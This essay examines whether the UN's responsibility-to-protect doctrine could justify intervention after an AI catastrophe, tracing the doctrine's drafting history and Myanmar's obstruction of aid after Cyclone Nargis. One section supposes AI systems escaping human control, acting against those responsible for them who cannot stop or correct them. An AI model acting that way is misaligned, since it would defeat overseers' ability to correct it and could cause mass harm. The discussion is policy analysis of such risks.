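# Cyclone Nargis, the responsibility to protect, and whether the doctrine could cover an AI catastrophe

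## The rules on intervention and the responsibility to protect

The responsibility to protect is a commitment that United Nations members made in 2005. Each state accepted a duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and together they declared that they were ready to act through the UN Security Council when a state was manifestly failing to protect its people from these crimes. In May 2008, France's foreign minister tried to apply the commitment to a natural disaster. Cyclone Nargis had struck Myanmar, whose military government was restricting foreign aid, and he proposed that the Council impose the aid. Most states refused, and the UN later confirmed that the doctrine covers only the four crimes.

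Suppose an AI system kills people on a large scale in some country, or brings down its power grid and hospitals, and the government refuses outside help. Does the responsibility to protect allow other states to intervene? The refusal to apply the doctrine to Cyclone Nargis in 2008 suggests that it does not, or at least that a high death toll and an obstinate government are not enough. But an AI system, unlike a cyclone, has makers and operators, which may bring some cases closer to the four crimes the doctrine covers. A fuller answer has to start from the rules on intervention that states had accepted before 2005, because the doctrine left them in place.

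### The Charter rules

Sovereignty here means a state's authority to govern its own territory without taking orders from outside. The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, rests on the "sovereign equality" of all its members, and two paragraphs of Article 2 protect that principle. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) gives the UN itself no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Disaster relief and the running of a data centre would both seem to be such matters. The ordinary rule that outside relief needs the affected state's consent is consistent with this principle.

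Both paragraphs have exceptions. Article 51 allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and Article 2(7) does not prevent enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace. Article 53 requires regional organisations to get the Security Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action.

Only the Security Council can use Chapter VII. It has five permanent members and ten elected for two-year terms, and under Article 25 every UN member agrees to carry out its decisions. The General Assembly, where all member states sit, can discuss a crisis and recommend measures but cannot order them. Before the Council can impose anything under Chapter VII, it must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then call on the parties to accept provisional measures,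 order steps short of force under Article 41, or authorise action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42. The steps short of force include cutting off trade, transport and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which would presumably include internet links. The Council does not have to try these steps first, because Article 42 also applies when it judges in advance that they would be inadequate.

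The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Article 39 does not require that anyone has committed a crime. In principle, the Council can therefore already act on a catastrophe, whatever its cause, if enough of its members are willing to call it a threat to the peace.

The voting rule is the harder limit. Under Article 27(3), a decision of this kind needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, so China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States can veto it alone. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but the Charter has no such rule for enforcement votes under Chapter VII. If an AI catastrophe began in one of the five permanent members, its government could therefore veto any enforcement measure against itself.

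The veto has also hampered the responsibility to protect in the atrocity cases it was written for. In the United Nations' *Responsibility to protect* (2025), a report marking twenty years of the commitment, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that the veto often paralyses the Council. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to refrain voluntarily from using it in cases of mass atrocity, and 118 states had supported the idea by July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. Even if all five permanent members agreed, the restraint would apply only to atrocities, so it would not obviously help with a disaster that fell outside the four crimes.

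### Paragraphs 138 and 139

The Council already had all these powers in 1994, when it failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and in 1999, when NATO intervened in Kosovo without its authorisation. In 2000 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, asked governments how they would respond to another Rwanda if they would not accept humanitarian intervention. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), which Canada had set up, answered in 2001 with a proposal it called the "responsibility to protect". States accepted a narrower version at the 2005 World Summit, in two paragraphs of the outcome document. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* reproduces both paragraphs in full.

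Under paragraph 138, each state "has the responsibility to protect its populations" from the four crimes, which includes preventing the crimes and incitement to them. The duty covers everyone on the state's territory, citizens or not. Other states should encourage and help it to meet this duty and support the UN in building an early warning capacity.

Paragraph 139 takes the others further, in two stages. The international community, acting through the UN, has a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means to help protect populations from the four crimes. Beyond that, the assembled leaders declared that "we are prepared to take collective action, in a timely and decisive manner", and they attached conditions:

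- the action goes through the Security Council and accords with the Charter, including Chapter VII;
- states decide on it case by case, and in cooperation with regional organisations where appropriate;
- peaceful means are inadequate;
- national authorities are manifestly failing to protect their populations from the four crimes.

The leaders accepted a responsibility to use peaceful means, but they said only that they were prepared to use coercion case by case, which is a much weaker commitment. A Council that does nothing during a massacre fails the victims, but it has arguably broken no promise in the second half of the paragraph.

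Manifest failure, the threshold in the last condition, concerns only the four crimes. A government can fail its people disastrously in other ways without meeting it, for example by neglecting flood defences or putting an untested AI system in charge of the grid. The text also leaves open who judges. In the General Assembly's debate of July 2026, according to the United Nations record, Cuba's delegate objected that no clear criteria settle who determines when the principle applies and that the result could be arbitrary. For coercive measures, the Council decides in practice, by a vote subject to the veto. It still has no criteria to apply, so the objection has some weight.

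In January 2009 Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, divided the commitment into three "pillars" in the United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (2009), and diplomats have used the labels ever since. Pillar one is the state's responsibility to protect its own population. Pillar two is help from other states in meeting that responsibility, and pillar three is a timely and decisive response when a state is manifestly failing to meet it. Ban stressed that pillar three includes mediation and the other peaceful measures of Chapter VI, since people often associate it with soldiers. His example was Kenya, where outside diplomacy after a disputed election helped to avoid further bloodshed a few months before Nargis. He also insisted that states need not work through the pillars in order.

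None of this created a new right to use force. The Summit Outcome is a General Assembly resolution, and the United Nations describes the two paragraphs as a "political commitment" that rests on existing legal duties. Treaties and customary law already obliged states to prevent and punish genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity before 2005. Ban stated in the 2009 United Nations report that the doctrine "does not alter, indeed it reinforces" the duty to refrain from using force except in conformity with the Charter.

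A state that wanted to intervene in another without the Council's approval would thus gain nothing in law by invoking the responsibility to protect. The Council does not need the doctrine to use Chapter VII. The doctrine's effect is political. A government that joined the consensus of 2005 can hardly claim that mass murder inside its borders is its own affair, and other governments find it harder to ignore the killing. The dispute over whether the doctrine covers cyclones or AI systems is mostly about this political effect. It is still worth having, because a minister who can cite a promise made by every government has a stronger case than one who cannot.

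### The four crimes

Because both paragraphs refer only to the four crimes, their definitions set the doctrine's reach. Three of them have definitions in treaties, which the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Defining the four mass atrocity crimes* lists: the Genocide Convention of 1948, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 with their protocols of 1977, and the Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. In a sentence each:

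- Genocide, under the convention text in the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, is killing members of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, or any of four other listed acts, with intent to destroy the group as such, in whole or in part.
- A war crime is a violation of the laws of armed conflict for which individuals bear criminal responsibility, such as an intentional attack on civilians, and it can occur only in the context of an armed conflict.
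- A crime against humanity, in the Rome Statute wording that the University of Nottingham's *Widespread or systematic attack* reproduces, is a grave act such as murder or extermination that forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, where the perpetrator knows of the attack.
- Ethnic cleansing is the use of force or intimidation to remove a group from an area and so make the area ethnically homogeneous; it has no legal definition of its own, as UNRIC's *War crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, ethnic cleansing* explains, but the acts involved may amount to one of the other three crimes.

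All of these crimes are acts by people against other people, and no number of deaths is enough by itself. Genocide requires that victims be targeted because of the group they belong to, and the United Nations calls the intent behind it the most difficult element to determine. An AI failure that killed people at random would almost certainly not be genocide, and in peacetime it could not be a war crime. Crimes against humanity are the category most likely to apply, since they can occur without a war and against any civilian population. Those who wanted to force aid into Myanmar used the same category, arguing that blocking relief could itself amount to an attack on civilians.

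The African Union has a treaty right to intervene in its member states on almost the same grounds. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act of 2000 provided for intervention in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, and it also left out disasters.

Debates on the doctrine now include AI, though so far mainly as a means of committing the four crimes. At the General Assembly meeting of July 2026, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026), 11 speakers on behalf of 18 states raised the risks of new technologies, including AI. South Korea's delegate warned that these technologies were changing how perpetrators incite, plan and commit atrocities. The great majority of speakers reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139. Guterres came slightly closer to the question of an AI catastrophe in the United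 Nations report of 2025, where he noted that cyberattacks had damaged critical infrastructure and disrupted services such as healthcare, though he was writing about new technologies in war.

### Loss of control and AI catastrophe

Specialists have not settled on a definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found disagreement over how capable the AI system must be and whether people could ever regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly refers to "no clear path to regaining control". A broader definition seems more useful for questions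 about intervention, because other governments would have to decide what to do before anyone knew whether control could be regained. Here, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system causes mass death or the collapse of essential services, whether through loss of control or deliberate use. Much of this range overlaps with what Stix and colleagues call "bounded" loss of control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. Their "strict" category is human extinction, which would leave no one to intervene. An AI catastrophe does not require a superintelligent machine or one that seizes power. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people can lose control of things they depend on,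 such as the food supply, through AI disruption alone.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that an AI incident may occur in a single state while the systems involved become entrenched worldwide, so that a response will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". The measures he lists for severe cases include shutting down networks, computing infrastructure and, at the extreme, electric power. This makes the comparison with Nargis less exact, because the French proposal was about getting relief into Myanmar, while after an AI catastrophe other states might want to switch something off as well as send relief. A government willing to accept relief could well resist a shutdown.

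## How disasters entered the doctrine in 2001 and left it in 2005

Bernard Kouchner, the foreign minister behind the French proposal of 2008, had by then argued for about twenty years that outsiders may help people whose government obstructs aid. A doctor and co-founder of Médecins Sans Frontières, he began in the late 1980s to promote a *droit d'ingérence*, a right to interfere in another country on humanitarian grounds, which some of its French advocates called a duty. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2015) describes a French account in which the country's aid workers and philosophers prepared the ground for the responsibility to protect, and in which invoking the right leads almost automatically to a forceful response.

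Few governments elsewhere agreed. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who co-chaired ICISS, recalls in *The Birth of R2P* (2026) that the global North widely advocated the right but rarely applied it, and that the global South hated it. The UN General Assembly had twice affirmed nearly the opposite for disasters.

### Disaster aid and consent

In December 1988 the Assembly adopted Resolution 43/131, *Humanitarian assistance to victims of natural disasters and similar emergency situations* (1988), without a vote. France and 16 other states, including Bangladesh, Chad and the Philippines, had sponsored a draft that year with almost the same title, *Humanitarian assistance to victims of natural disasters and other emergency situations* (1988). The resolution partly matched Kouchner's position. The Assembly called it an offence to human dignity to leave disaster victims without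 help and invited affected states to make relief organisations' work easier. But it also reaffirmed those states' sovereignty and their primary role in starting, organising and running relief on their own territory.

Resolution 46/182, of December 1991, contains the guiding principles for the UN's emergency aid and is plainer about consent. Under these principles, aid should have the consent of the affected country and should in principle follow an appeal from it. The words "in principle" allow some exceptions, perhaps for a country with no working government to make an appeal, but hardly for one whose government refuses aid. The Assembly reaffirmed these principles in *International cooperation on humanitarian assistance in the field of natural disasters* (2008), seven months after Nargis.

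Neither resolution gave anyone a right to enter. In *Humanitarian assistance* (1998), the lawyers Hardcastle and Chua were still arguing "towards a right of access" to disaster victims, which suggests that states had not yet accepted one. They began with the famine in North Korea, which by some estimates had killed more than two million people in 1997 and 1998.

### The 2001 report

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) went well beyond the two resolutions. Its twelve members held five meetings, consulted more than 200 people around the world, and agreed unanimously on the text of *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001). According to the co-chairs' foreword, though, some commissioners would have preferred a wider range of grounds for military intervention and others a narrower one.

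They settled on a "just cause" threshold with two branches. Other states may use force to halt or avert:

- loss of life on a large scale, whether it has begun or is only feared, and whether or not anyone intends genocide, if it results from deliberate state action, from a state's neglect or inability to act, or from the collapse of the state;
- ethnic cleansing on a large scale, by killing, forced expulsion, terror or rape.

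The commissioners put no number on "large scale". They allowed force before the killing started if there was clear evidence that it was coming, because otherwise the world would have to wait for a genocide to begin before acting.

They then listed six kinds of situation that would typically meet the threshold. Five concern killing, ethnic cleansing, grave international crimes, or the starvation and civil war that follow when a state collapses. The sixth is "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" where both the state is unwilling or unable to cope or to call for help, and significant loss of life is occurring or threatened.

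This clause does not require anyone to have committed a crime. It would cover a government that wants to save its people but lacks the means, as well as one that turns relief ships away. The general threshold does not require a particular kind of disaster. An AI catastrophe is neither natural nor environmental, but it would have met the first branch of the threshold as written if it killed people on a large scale and the state neglected to act or could not.

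The commissioners rejected force as a response to political repression short of killing, or to the overthrow of an elected government. They left the rescue of a state's own nationals abroad to the existing law of self-defence.

Just cause was one of six conditions. The other five apply to disasters as much as to massacres:

- Right intention: the main purpose must be to halt or avert suffering, which joint action and support from the region and the victims help to show.
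- Last resort: there must be reasonable grounds to believe that milder measures would fail, though states need not have tried each one.
- Proportional means: the operation must be the smallest and shortest that will do the job.
- Reasonable prospects: it must have a fair chance of success and must not be likely to do more harm than inaction.
- Right authority: the Security Council should authorise it.

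The commissioners accepted that the test of reasonable prospects would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council. They asked the permanent members not to use the veto where their vital interests were not involved and a majority favoured action. If the Council still failed to act, the General Assembly could take the matter up in an emergency session, or a regional organisation could intervene and seek the Council's authorisation afterwards. So even with a disaster clause, the 2001 proposal would not have made it easy to land aid by force in a country whose government opposed it.

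### What the commissioners intended

On 12 May 2008, a few days after the French proposal, Evans wrote in the International Crisis Group's *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities* that the doctrine "as it was originally conceived" was not about human security in general or protecting people from natural disasters. But later in the same article, he quoted the disaster clause and said the commission had "anticipated just this situation".

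The two statements are hard to reconcile. Evans connected them by suggesting that a government that denies relief to the dying may be committing a crime against humanity, which would bring the case under the doctrine. This argument covers the clause's reference to unwilling governments but not its reference to governments that are unable to cope, since a poor state overwhelmed by a flood has committed no crime.

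A year later, in *The Responsibility to Protect in Environmental Emergencies* (2009), Evans told an audience of international lawyers that such emergencies were "clearly not intended" to come under the descriptions of mass atrocity crimes in the summit text and "the relevant lead-up reports". Taken literally, this is true even of the 2001 report, because its disaster clause is separate from the atrocity crimes. But a listener would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the commission had left disasters out. In the same talk, Evans counted the ICISS report among the doctrine's preparatory works.

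His claim about the commission's purpose is better supported. Canada set up ICISS in response to Annan's question about another Rwanda, and the co-chairs wrote in their foreword that they wanted "no more Rwandas". The report's synopsis has no disaster clause. Its basic principle refers to harm from "internal war, insurgency, repression or state failure", and its duty of prevention concerns conflict and other "man-made crises". But the foreword lists starvation among the avoidable catastrophes from which states must protect their citizens, and the synopsis does include deaths from state neglect. The most likely explanation is that the commissioners had massacres in mind, wrote a threshold broad enough to include disasters, and then noticed and accepted that it did.

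Evans's better argument is practical. He told the lawyers that a doctrine for "protecting everybody from everything" would protect nobody from anything, because governments that had accepted it for mass murder would withdraw their support. That is a good reason to narrow the doctrine, but it is not evidence of what twelve people agreed in 2001. His denial was still influential. In a footnote to the published version of the 2009 talk, he noted that his May 2008 article had circulated widely in the UN and appeared to have influenced the debate.

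Some founders were less strict. In an article that Evans discusses, Lloyd Axworthy, who launched ICISS as Canada's foreign minister, and Allan Rock, who negotiated the 2005 text as Canada's UN ambassador, argued that the doctrine's underlying principles could apply to other global problems, particularly climate change. One of those principles is that the world should not treat one state's failure or refusal to act as final. An AI catastrophe would easily fit that principle, but only by analogy. Axworthy and Rock conceded in a footnote that the responsibility to protect itself applies only to mass atrocity crimes.

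### From the High-level Panel to the summit

The disaster clause disappeared in December 2004, before governments began to negotiate. Annan had appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change to prepare proposals for the World Summit, and Evans, one of its 16 members, made it his priority to get the responsibility to protect endorsed. *Constructing the Responsibility to Protect* (Pollentine, 2012), a thesis that follows the wording from draft to draft, reprints the panel's text. The panel endorsed collective action against ethnic cleansing, serious violations of humanitarian law, and "genocide and other large scale killing". It kept the commission's phrase "avoidable catastrophe", but every example it gave has a perpetrator: murder, rape, expulsion, and "deliberate starvation and exposure to disease". In its passages on the doctrine, the panel gave no reason for leaving out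 natural disasters.

Annan's own report to the summit, in March 2005, had a shorter list: genocide, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. War crimes came back in the first summit draft, and the list stayed the same from then on, though the number of times it appeared changed.

| Text | Harms covered | Test for the state |
|---|---|---|
| ICISS, December 2001 | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing; disasters among the examples | Unwilling or unable |
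| High-level Panel, December 2004 | Genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing, serious violations of humanitarian law | Powerless or unwilling |
| Annan, March 2005 | Genocide, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity | Unwilling or unable |
| Draft of 3 June 2005 | The four crimes, listed once | None; peaceful means appear insufficient |
| Draft of 22 July | The four crimes, listed once | Unwilling or unable |
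| Draft of 10 August | The four crimes, listed three times | Unwilling or unable |
| Draft of 6 September | The four crimes, listed three times | Failing to protect (not yet agreed) |
| Draft of 12 September and final text | The four crimes, listed six times | Manifestly failing |

The early drafts left room to argue that the doctrine covered the victims of a cyclone. In June the opening sentence gave each state a responsibility to protect civilian populations, without specifying from what. In July the sentence on collective action referred to authorities "unwilling or unable to protect their populations", also without naming a harm, though the words "in this context" pointed back to the four crimes. Negotiators tied the opening sentence to those crimes in August and the threshold for collective action in September.

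Procedure explains much of the timing. Until August, diplomats appointed by the Assembly's president, Jean Ping, wrote the drafts based on what they took to be the general view. Then John Bolton, the new American ambassador, demanded hundreds of changes throughout the summit document, and delegations began to negotiate it line by line. They still had not finished on the day before the summit, when Annan and Ping removed whatever remained in dispute and presented the rest as a take-it-or-leave-it text.

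Nearly everyone wanted a short list, for different reasons. Pollentine names Egypt, Algeria, India, Pakistan, Cuba, Venezuela, Jamaica, Belarus and Iran as the hostile group. Russia was also generally opposed, and China would have been happy with no mention of the doctrine. A larger group of states was cautious because they feared that powerful states would use the doctrine as a pretext. Many of them believed the United States had used humanitarian arguments this way in Iraq. China, Russia and South Korea were among the critics of the phrase "unwilling or unable", although South Korea supported the doctrine. Outsiders would have had to judge a government's motives to apply the phrase, so the negotiators replaced it with manifest failure, which was supposed to rest on evidence.

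The main supporters, including Canada, Britain, other EU members, Rwanda and South Africa, accepted the narrow list to get an agreement. Rock told Pollentine that if he had been an ambassador from a vulnerable country, he too would have wanted to define the doctrine "as narrowly as possible", and that its supporters had tried to do so.

The United States made the most significant attempt to change the list. Bolton proposed adding "other large-scale atrocities", so that governments would not lose time arguing over whether a massacre was legally genocide. He also wanted to make clear that only large-scale war crimes would count. The addition failed, and would not have covered a cyclone anyway.

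Some delegations also questioned including ethnic cleansing, which, unlike the other three, is not a separate crime in the Rome Statute. Its supporters kept it on the list because they felt that the UN's record in the 1990s made it necessary. Legal consistency did not decide the list, so a group of states that cared enough about disasters could have made a similar case for including them.

Murthy and Kurtz (2015), in *International Responsibility as Solidarity*, offer a reason why none did, drawing on nearly all the available statements around the summit and on interviews in Berlin, Delhi and London. In their account, the negotiations changed what the doctrine meant. ICISS had written about intervention against governments that failed their people. By September 2005, delegates were talking mostly about helping governments that faced violence from rebels and other armed groups, and they left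 the Security Council to decide case by case whether to intervene without consent.

A disaster clause was of little use in that negotiation. When a government wants help after a flood, other states can already send it under Resolution 46/182. The clause would have added something only where a government refused help or could not ask for it, and most delegations were trying to limit intervention without consent.

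### Whether states excluded disasters on purpose

The panel's sixteen members, rather than the member states, dropped disasters from the doctrine. No summit draft contained a disaster clause for governments to strike. Pollentine found that the scope was set at the four crimes from the outset and that there was very little serious discussion of their substance.

But governments closed the list deliberately. Wherever the text mentioned the duty to protect without saying what people should be protected from, they inserted the four crimes. A government that insisted on a closed list does not need to show that it considered and rejected everything left off it, whether disasters or AI systems.

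Evans says there is "no substance" in the criticism that the summit fell short of the commission's report, and the only loss he singles out is the conditions for using force. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* more accurately describes the Assembly as having narrowed the commission's grounds for protection to the four crimes.

Ramesh Thakur, another of the commissioners, made most of the case in 2008, in E-International Relations' *Burma and the responsibility to protect*, that the drafting history could still support including disasters. He pointed out that ICISS had explicitly included natural catastrophes. He saw no morally significant difference between soldiers firing into a crowd and a government blocking help for disaster victims, and considered the conceptual difference one of degree.

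Yet Thakur did not conclude that the doctrine covered disasters. He wrote that the clause "was dropped by 2005" and that its exclusion mattered politically, because the consensus had not extended beyond atrocities that governments actively commit. Bringing disasters in "by the back door", he argued, would confirm suspicions of Western motives. Although he had sat on the independent commission, he added that the UN must act on the collective will of its members, not the commission's.

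His conclusion seems right. Lawyers use a treaty's drafting history mainly to settle wording that is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The Summit Outcome is not a treaty, and even if the same rule applied, the 2001 report would have no ambiguity to settle, because a cyclone is clearly not one of the four crimes. If anything, the history counts against including disasters, since an earlier text had the clause and every later one lacked it.

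Thakur thought one could still argue that the doctrine covered a government's conduct after a disaster. Crimes against humanity were on the 2005 list, and he wrote that the term seemed, at first sight, to apply to the Burmese generals' blocking of outside aid. He thought it would be short-sighted to rule the doctrine out if people began to die in large numbers from the cyclone's after-effects. This argument depends on what the generals did in the weeks after the storm and on what they knew, so it does not need the disaster clause that was dropped in 2005.

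## Cyclone Nargis: how aid was blocked and how it was let in

Cyclone Nargis came ashore in the Irrawaddy delta, in southern Myanmar, on the afternoon of 2 May 2008 and reached Yangon, the country's largest city, early the next morning. Winds reached 200 kilometres an hour, but most of the dead drowned. A storm surge about 3.6 metres high ran as far as 30 kilometres inland over flat farmland and swept away whole villages of wood and bamboo houses.

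The Tripartite Core Group's *Post-Nargis Joint Assessment* has the most complete figures. Myanmar's government, the UN and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), of which Myanmar is a member, compiled it that summer. The storm severely affected some 2.4 million people, about a third of those living in the townships it struck. It displaced up to 800,000 people and destroyed around 450,000 homes.

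### The death toll

Reported death tolls range from 78,000 to 140,000, mainly because only some include the missing. On 16 May the government announced 77,738 dead and 55,917 missing. On 24 June it revised these figures to 84,537 dead and 53,836 missing, a total of 138,373, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Burma cyclone toll tops 138 000 dead and missing* (2008). Officials later counted all the missing as dead, as Human Rights Watch's *I Want to Help My Own People* (2010) explains, and the usual figure of about 140,000 is this total rounded up. Accounts that give "more than 130,000" probably use the May figures.

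Even the higher figure may be too low. Myanmar had not held a full census for decades, and aid workers told The New York Times for *Burmese Endure in Spite of Junta, Aid Workers Say* (2008) that the count probably left out itinerant labourers in the salt marshes and shrimp farms. Villagers in remote areas told volunteers from Mandalay that more people had died than the government admitted, according to DVB's *Aid workers say cyclone toll exceeds junta's estimate* (2008).

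Better warnings would probably have prevented some of these deaths. On 30 April, Indian meteorologists gave their counterparts in Myanmar the storm's likely route, speed and place of landfall. A newspaper carried a warning from the head of Myanmar's weather service on the morning of 2 May, but Human Rights Watch found that the government issued no wider alert. Cyclone Sidr, which had gusts of similar strength, killed about 3,500 people in November 2007 in Bangladesh, which had storm shelters and a fairly widespread warning system. The comparison is rough, and it is hard to know how many people in such scattered villages could have reached a solid building in time. But the difference is so large that the failure to warn may well have killed more people than the obstruction of aid.

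### What the government blocked

On 6 May the government asked the UN for assistance, and over the next few days it accepted food, medicine and money. It objected mainly to foreign staff and foreign military equipment, and wanted to hand out the supplies itself.

Ford (2010), in *Is the Failure to Respond Appropriately to a Natural Disaster a Crime*, collected the press reports that give the dates of most of the restrictions. Ford, who had prosecuted former Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia, warned that a criminal investigation would probably find the facts far more complex than the newspapers suggested. His caution applies to the events described below.

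By 7 May, UN disaster assessment officials were waiting for visas, and the government was refusing to admit a team from the United States Agency for International Development. A day later, 50 to 100 UN aid workers were waiting. The government appointed a minister to oversee visa applications, which Open Society Foundations (2008) called additional red tape in a 9 May briefing. By 14 May, the UN had received visas for fewer than half of the 100 or more staff who had applied. The government later said it had issued 815 visas to foreign aid and medical workers in the first month, but it never let the American team in.

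On 8 May officials turned back an aircraft that had arrived with a search-and-rescue team. The next day the government announced that it would accept relief supplies but not foreign relief workers. At about the same time it seized all the food and equipment that the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, had brought into the country. Officials had already held up a shipment of the agency's high-energy biscuits for a day because they wanted to control its distribution. The UN children's fund UNICEF, the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) were still able to deliver aid.

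With some exceptions, the authorities barred foreigners from the delta for three weeks, even aid workers who had visas. In the delta town of Bogale, officials tolerated MSF's foreign staff but did not let them work in the surrounding area, according to the organisation's *One month after Nargis, hope and despair*. MSF's Burmese staff continued working without them.

French and British naval vessels were in position to deliver aid by 8 May, and by 13 May the United States had a dozen transport helicopters ready, with another dozen on the way. The government refused them all, and the American ships left on 5 June without delivering their cargo. But the government did let American relief planes land at Yangon from 12 May. By July, according to the Tripartite Core Group, 185 of the 528 relief flights into the country had been American.

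The authorities also obstructed Burmese citizens who tried to help. Police at checkpoints warned them not to distribute aid, and soldiers confiscated supplies from some of them. *After the Storm* describes officials blocking cars from six in the morning to limit private donations and arresting people on their way home from the delta. In 2010, Human Rights Watch was still calling for the release of the comedian Zargana and 20 other Burmese aid workers arrested over their relief work. The directors of several relief organisations alleged that the army was stealing or diverting foreign aid.

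Several agencies tried to measure the effect on access while the restrictions were in force:

| Date in 2008 | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Share of needed aid the government was letting in (World Food Programme) | 10% |
| About 13 May | Share of urgently needed food the agency could bring in (World Food Programme) | 20% |
| 13 May | Share of people in need whom aid had reached (UN relief office, OCHA) | Under a third |
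| About 24 May | Share of the 2.4 million victims whom aid had reached | 25% |
| June | The same, counting aid from the UN, the Red Cross and international organisations (OCHA) | About 54% |

The apparent fall from a third to a quarter in late May reflects higher estimates of the number of people affected, not a decline in relief. Estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9 million in mid-May, and the total later rose to 2.4 million. The last row comes from OCHA's *Cyclone Nargis* situation reports, which put the number reached at 1.3 million. That figure leaves out help from Burmese volunteers, who had got to many places first. PRI's *Burma's cyclone survivors help themselves* (2008) reports that an international team touring the area in June found that nearly every town had received some aid. The people whom agencies had "not reached" were often short of food and shelter, but many had received something.

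### Why the government refused help

The storm struck eight days before a referendum on a new constitution that the generals had drawn up and were determined to pass. They held the vote on 10 May as planned, postponing it to 24 May only in Yangon and the worst-hit areas. Human Rights Watch blamed the restrictions on the government's obsession with the referendum, its hostility to the outside world and its own part in diverting aid. The timing fits the first explanation, since foreign aid workers first entered the delta under the new rules on 27 May, three days after the postponed vote.

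The evidence that the generals feared an invasion is indirect but fairly persuasive. President Bush had tightened sanctions on Myanmar the day before the cyclone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyclone Nargis and Burma's Constitutional Referendum*. Eight months earlier, the army had crushed protests that included Buddhist monks, and Western governments had condemned the crackdown. After the cyclone, some of those governments had military ships near the coast, and their ministers were discussing whether to deliver aid without consent. On 16 May, Myanmar's ambassador to the UN accused France of sending a warship. French diplomats replied that the ship was carrying 1,500 tons of relief supplies, but a ship with helicopters and the means to land supplies could also land troops.

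The government accepted American goods on cargo planes that landed at an airport it controlled, but refused American rescue teams, helicopters and ships. If it had simply wanted the survivors to go without aid, it would have had little reason to accept the planes.

Pride probably mattered as well. Zargana told Human Rights Watch before his arrest that the government wanted to persuade the world it had "already saved its people". On 24 May the government declared the emergency phase over, when aid had reached a quarter of the victims.

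The government described a prompt response in its own account, which the Tripartite Core Group printed unedited. It said that the prime minister convened a disaster committee on the morning of 3 May, that the government set aside 50 billion kyat (about $45 million), and that 419 camps sheltered about 380,000 people at the height of the relief effort. Human Rights Watch put the initial emergency fund at 5 million kyat, one ten-thousandth of the government's figure. The army cleared roads and state medical teams treated survivors, but the larger claims need independent support. By 8 May the government had committed seven helicopters to a disaster area almost twice the size of Lebanon.

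### How access opened

Direct pressure from the UN achieved little at first. Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General, said on 12 May that he felt "immense frustration" at the slow response. Than Shwe, the general who led the junta, had refused his phone calls, according to DW's *Burmese Leader Relents on Western Offers of Help* (2008). Thailand's prime minister went to Myanmar on 14 May and also failed to get foreign aid workers admitted, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 4*.

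ASEAN had more success. Myanmar let in an ASEAN assessment team in mid-May, and on 19 May ASEAN's foreign ministers met in Singapore to consider the team's recommendations. They agreed that ASEAN would lead the distribution of international aid through a task force headed by its Secretary-General, Surin Pitsuwan. Myanmar immediately agreed to take more aid from its neighbours. Cumberland's *Groundbreaking approach to disaster relief* dates the turning point to 21 May, when the government accepted a joint effort with ASEAN and the UN.

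Two days later Ban met Than Shwe for more than two hours in Naypyidaw, the capital. Than Shwe promised to admit all aid workers "regardless of nationalities" and to let the UN use Yangon airport as a logistics hub. Some accounts date the deal to 24 May, when newspapers reported it. When a journalist asked Ban whether he believed Than Shwe, Ban answered that the general had made the promise "in front of many senior generals", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's remarks to the press after his meeting*. A UN official quoted in Hürriyet's *Junta agreement opens door to more Myanmar aid* (2008) said that the aid workers had to be "genuine humanitarian workers" with a clear task. Foreign military ships and helicopters remained unwelcome.

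On 25 May, delegations from 51 countries met in Yangon to pledge money, and the conference agreed to set up the Tripartite Core Group. Its nine members came from Myanmar's government, ASEAN and the UN, and Myanmar's deputy foreign minister chaired it. The group worked from Yangon and handled the daily problems of getting aid and staff into the delta. On 2 June the government allowed aid agencies to set up a shared transport network, and ten helicopters eventually carried supplies to 89 remote places.

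This arrangement gave the generals much of what they wanted. They kept the chair, their main partner was ASEAN, which had no warships offshore, and they could present the opening as regional cooperation. An ASEAN official told Cumberland that "we had to be careful not to politicize the situation". Outside pressure may still have contributed to the opening. *Myanmar, the responsibility to protect, and the need for practical assistance* (Haacke, 2009) argues that Western countries used the doctrine's principles as a rhetorical device to influence both Myanmar and ASEAN.

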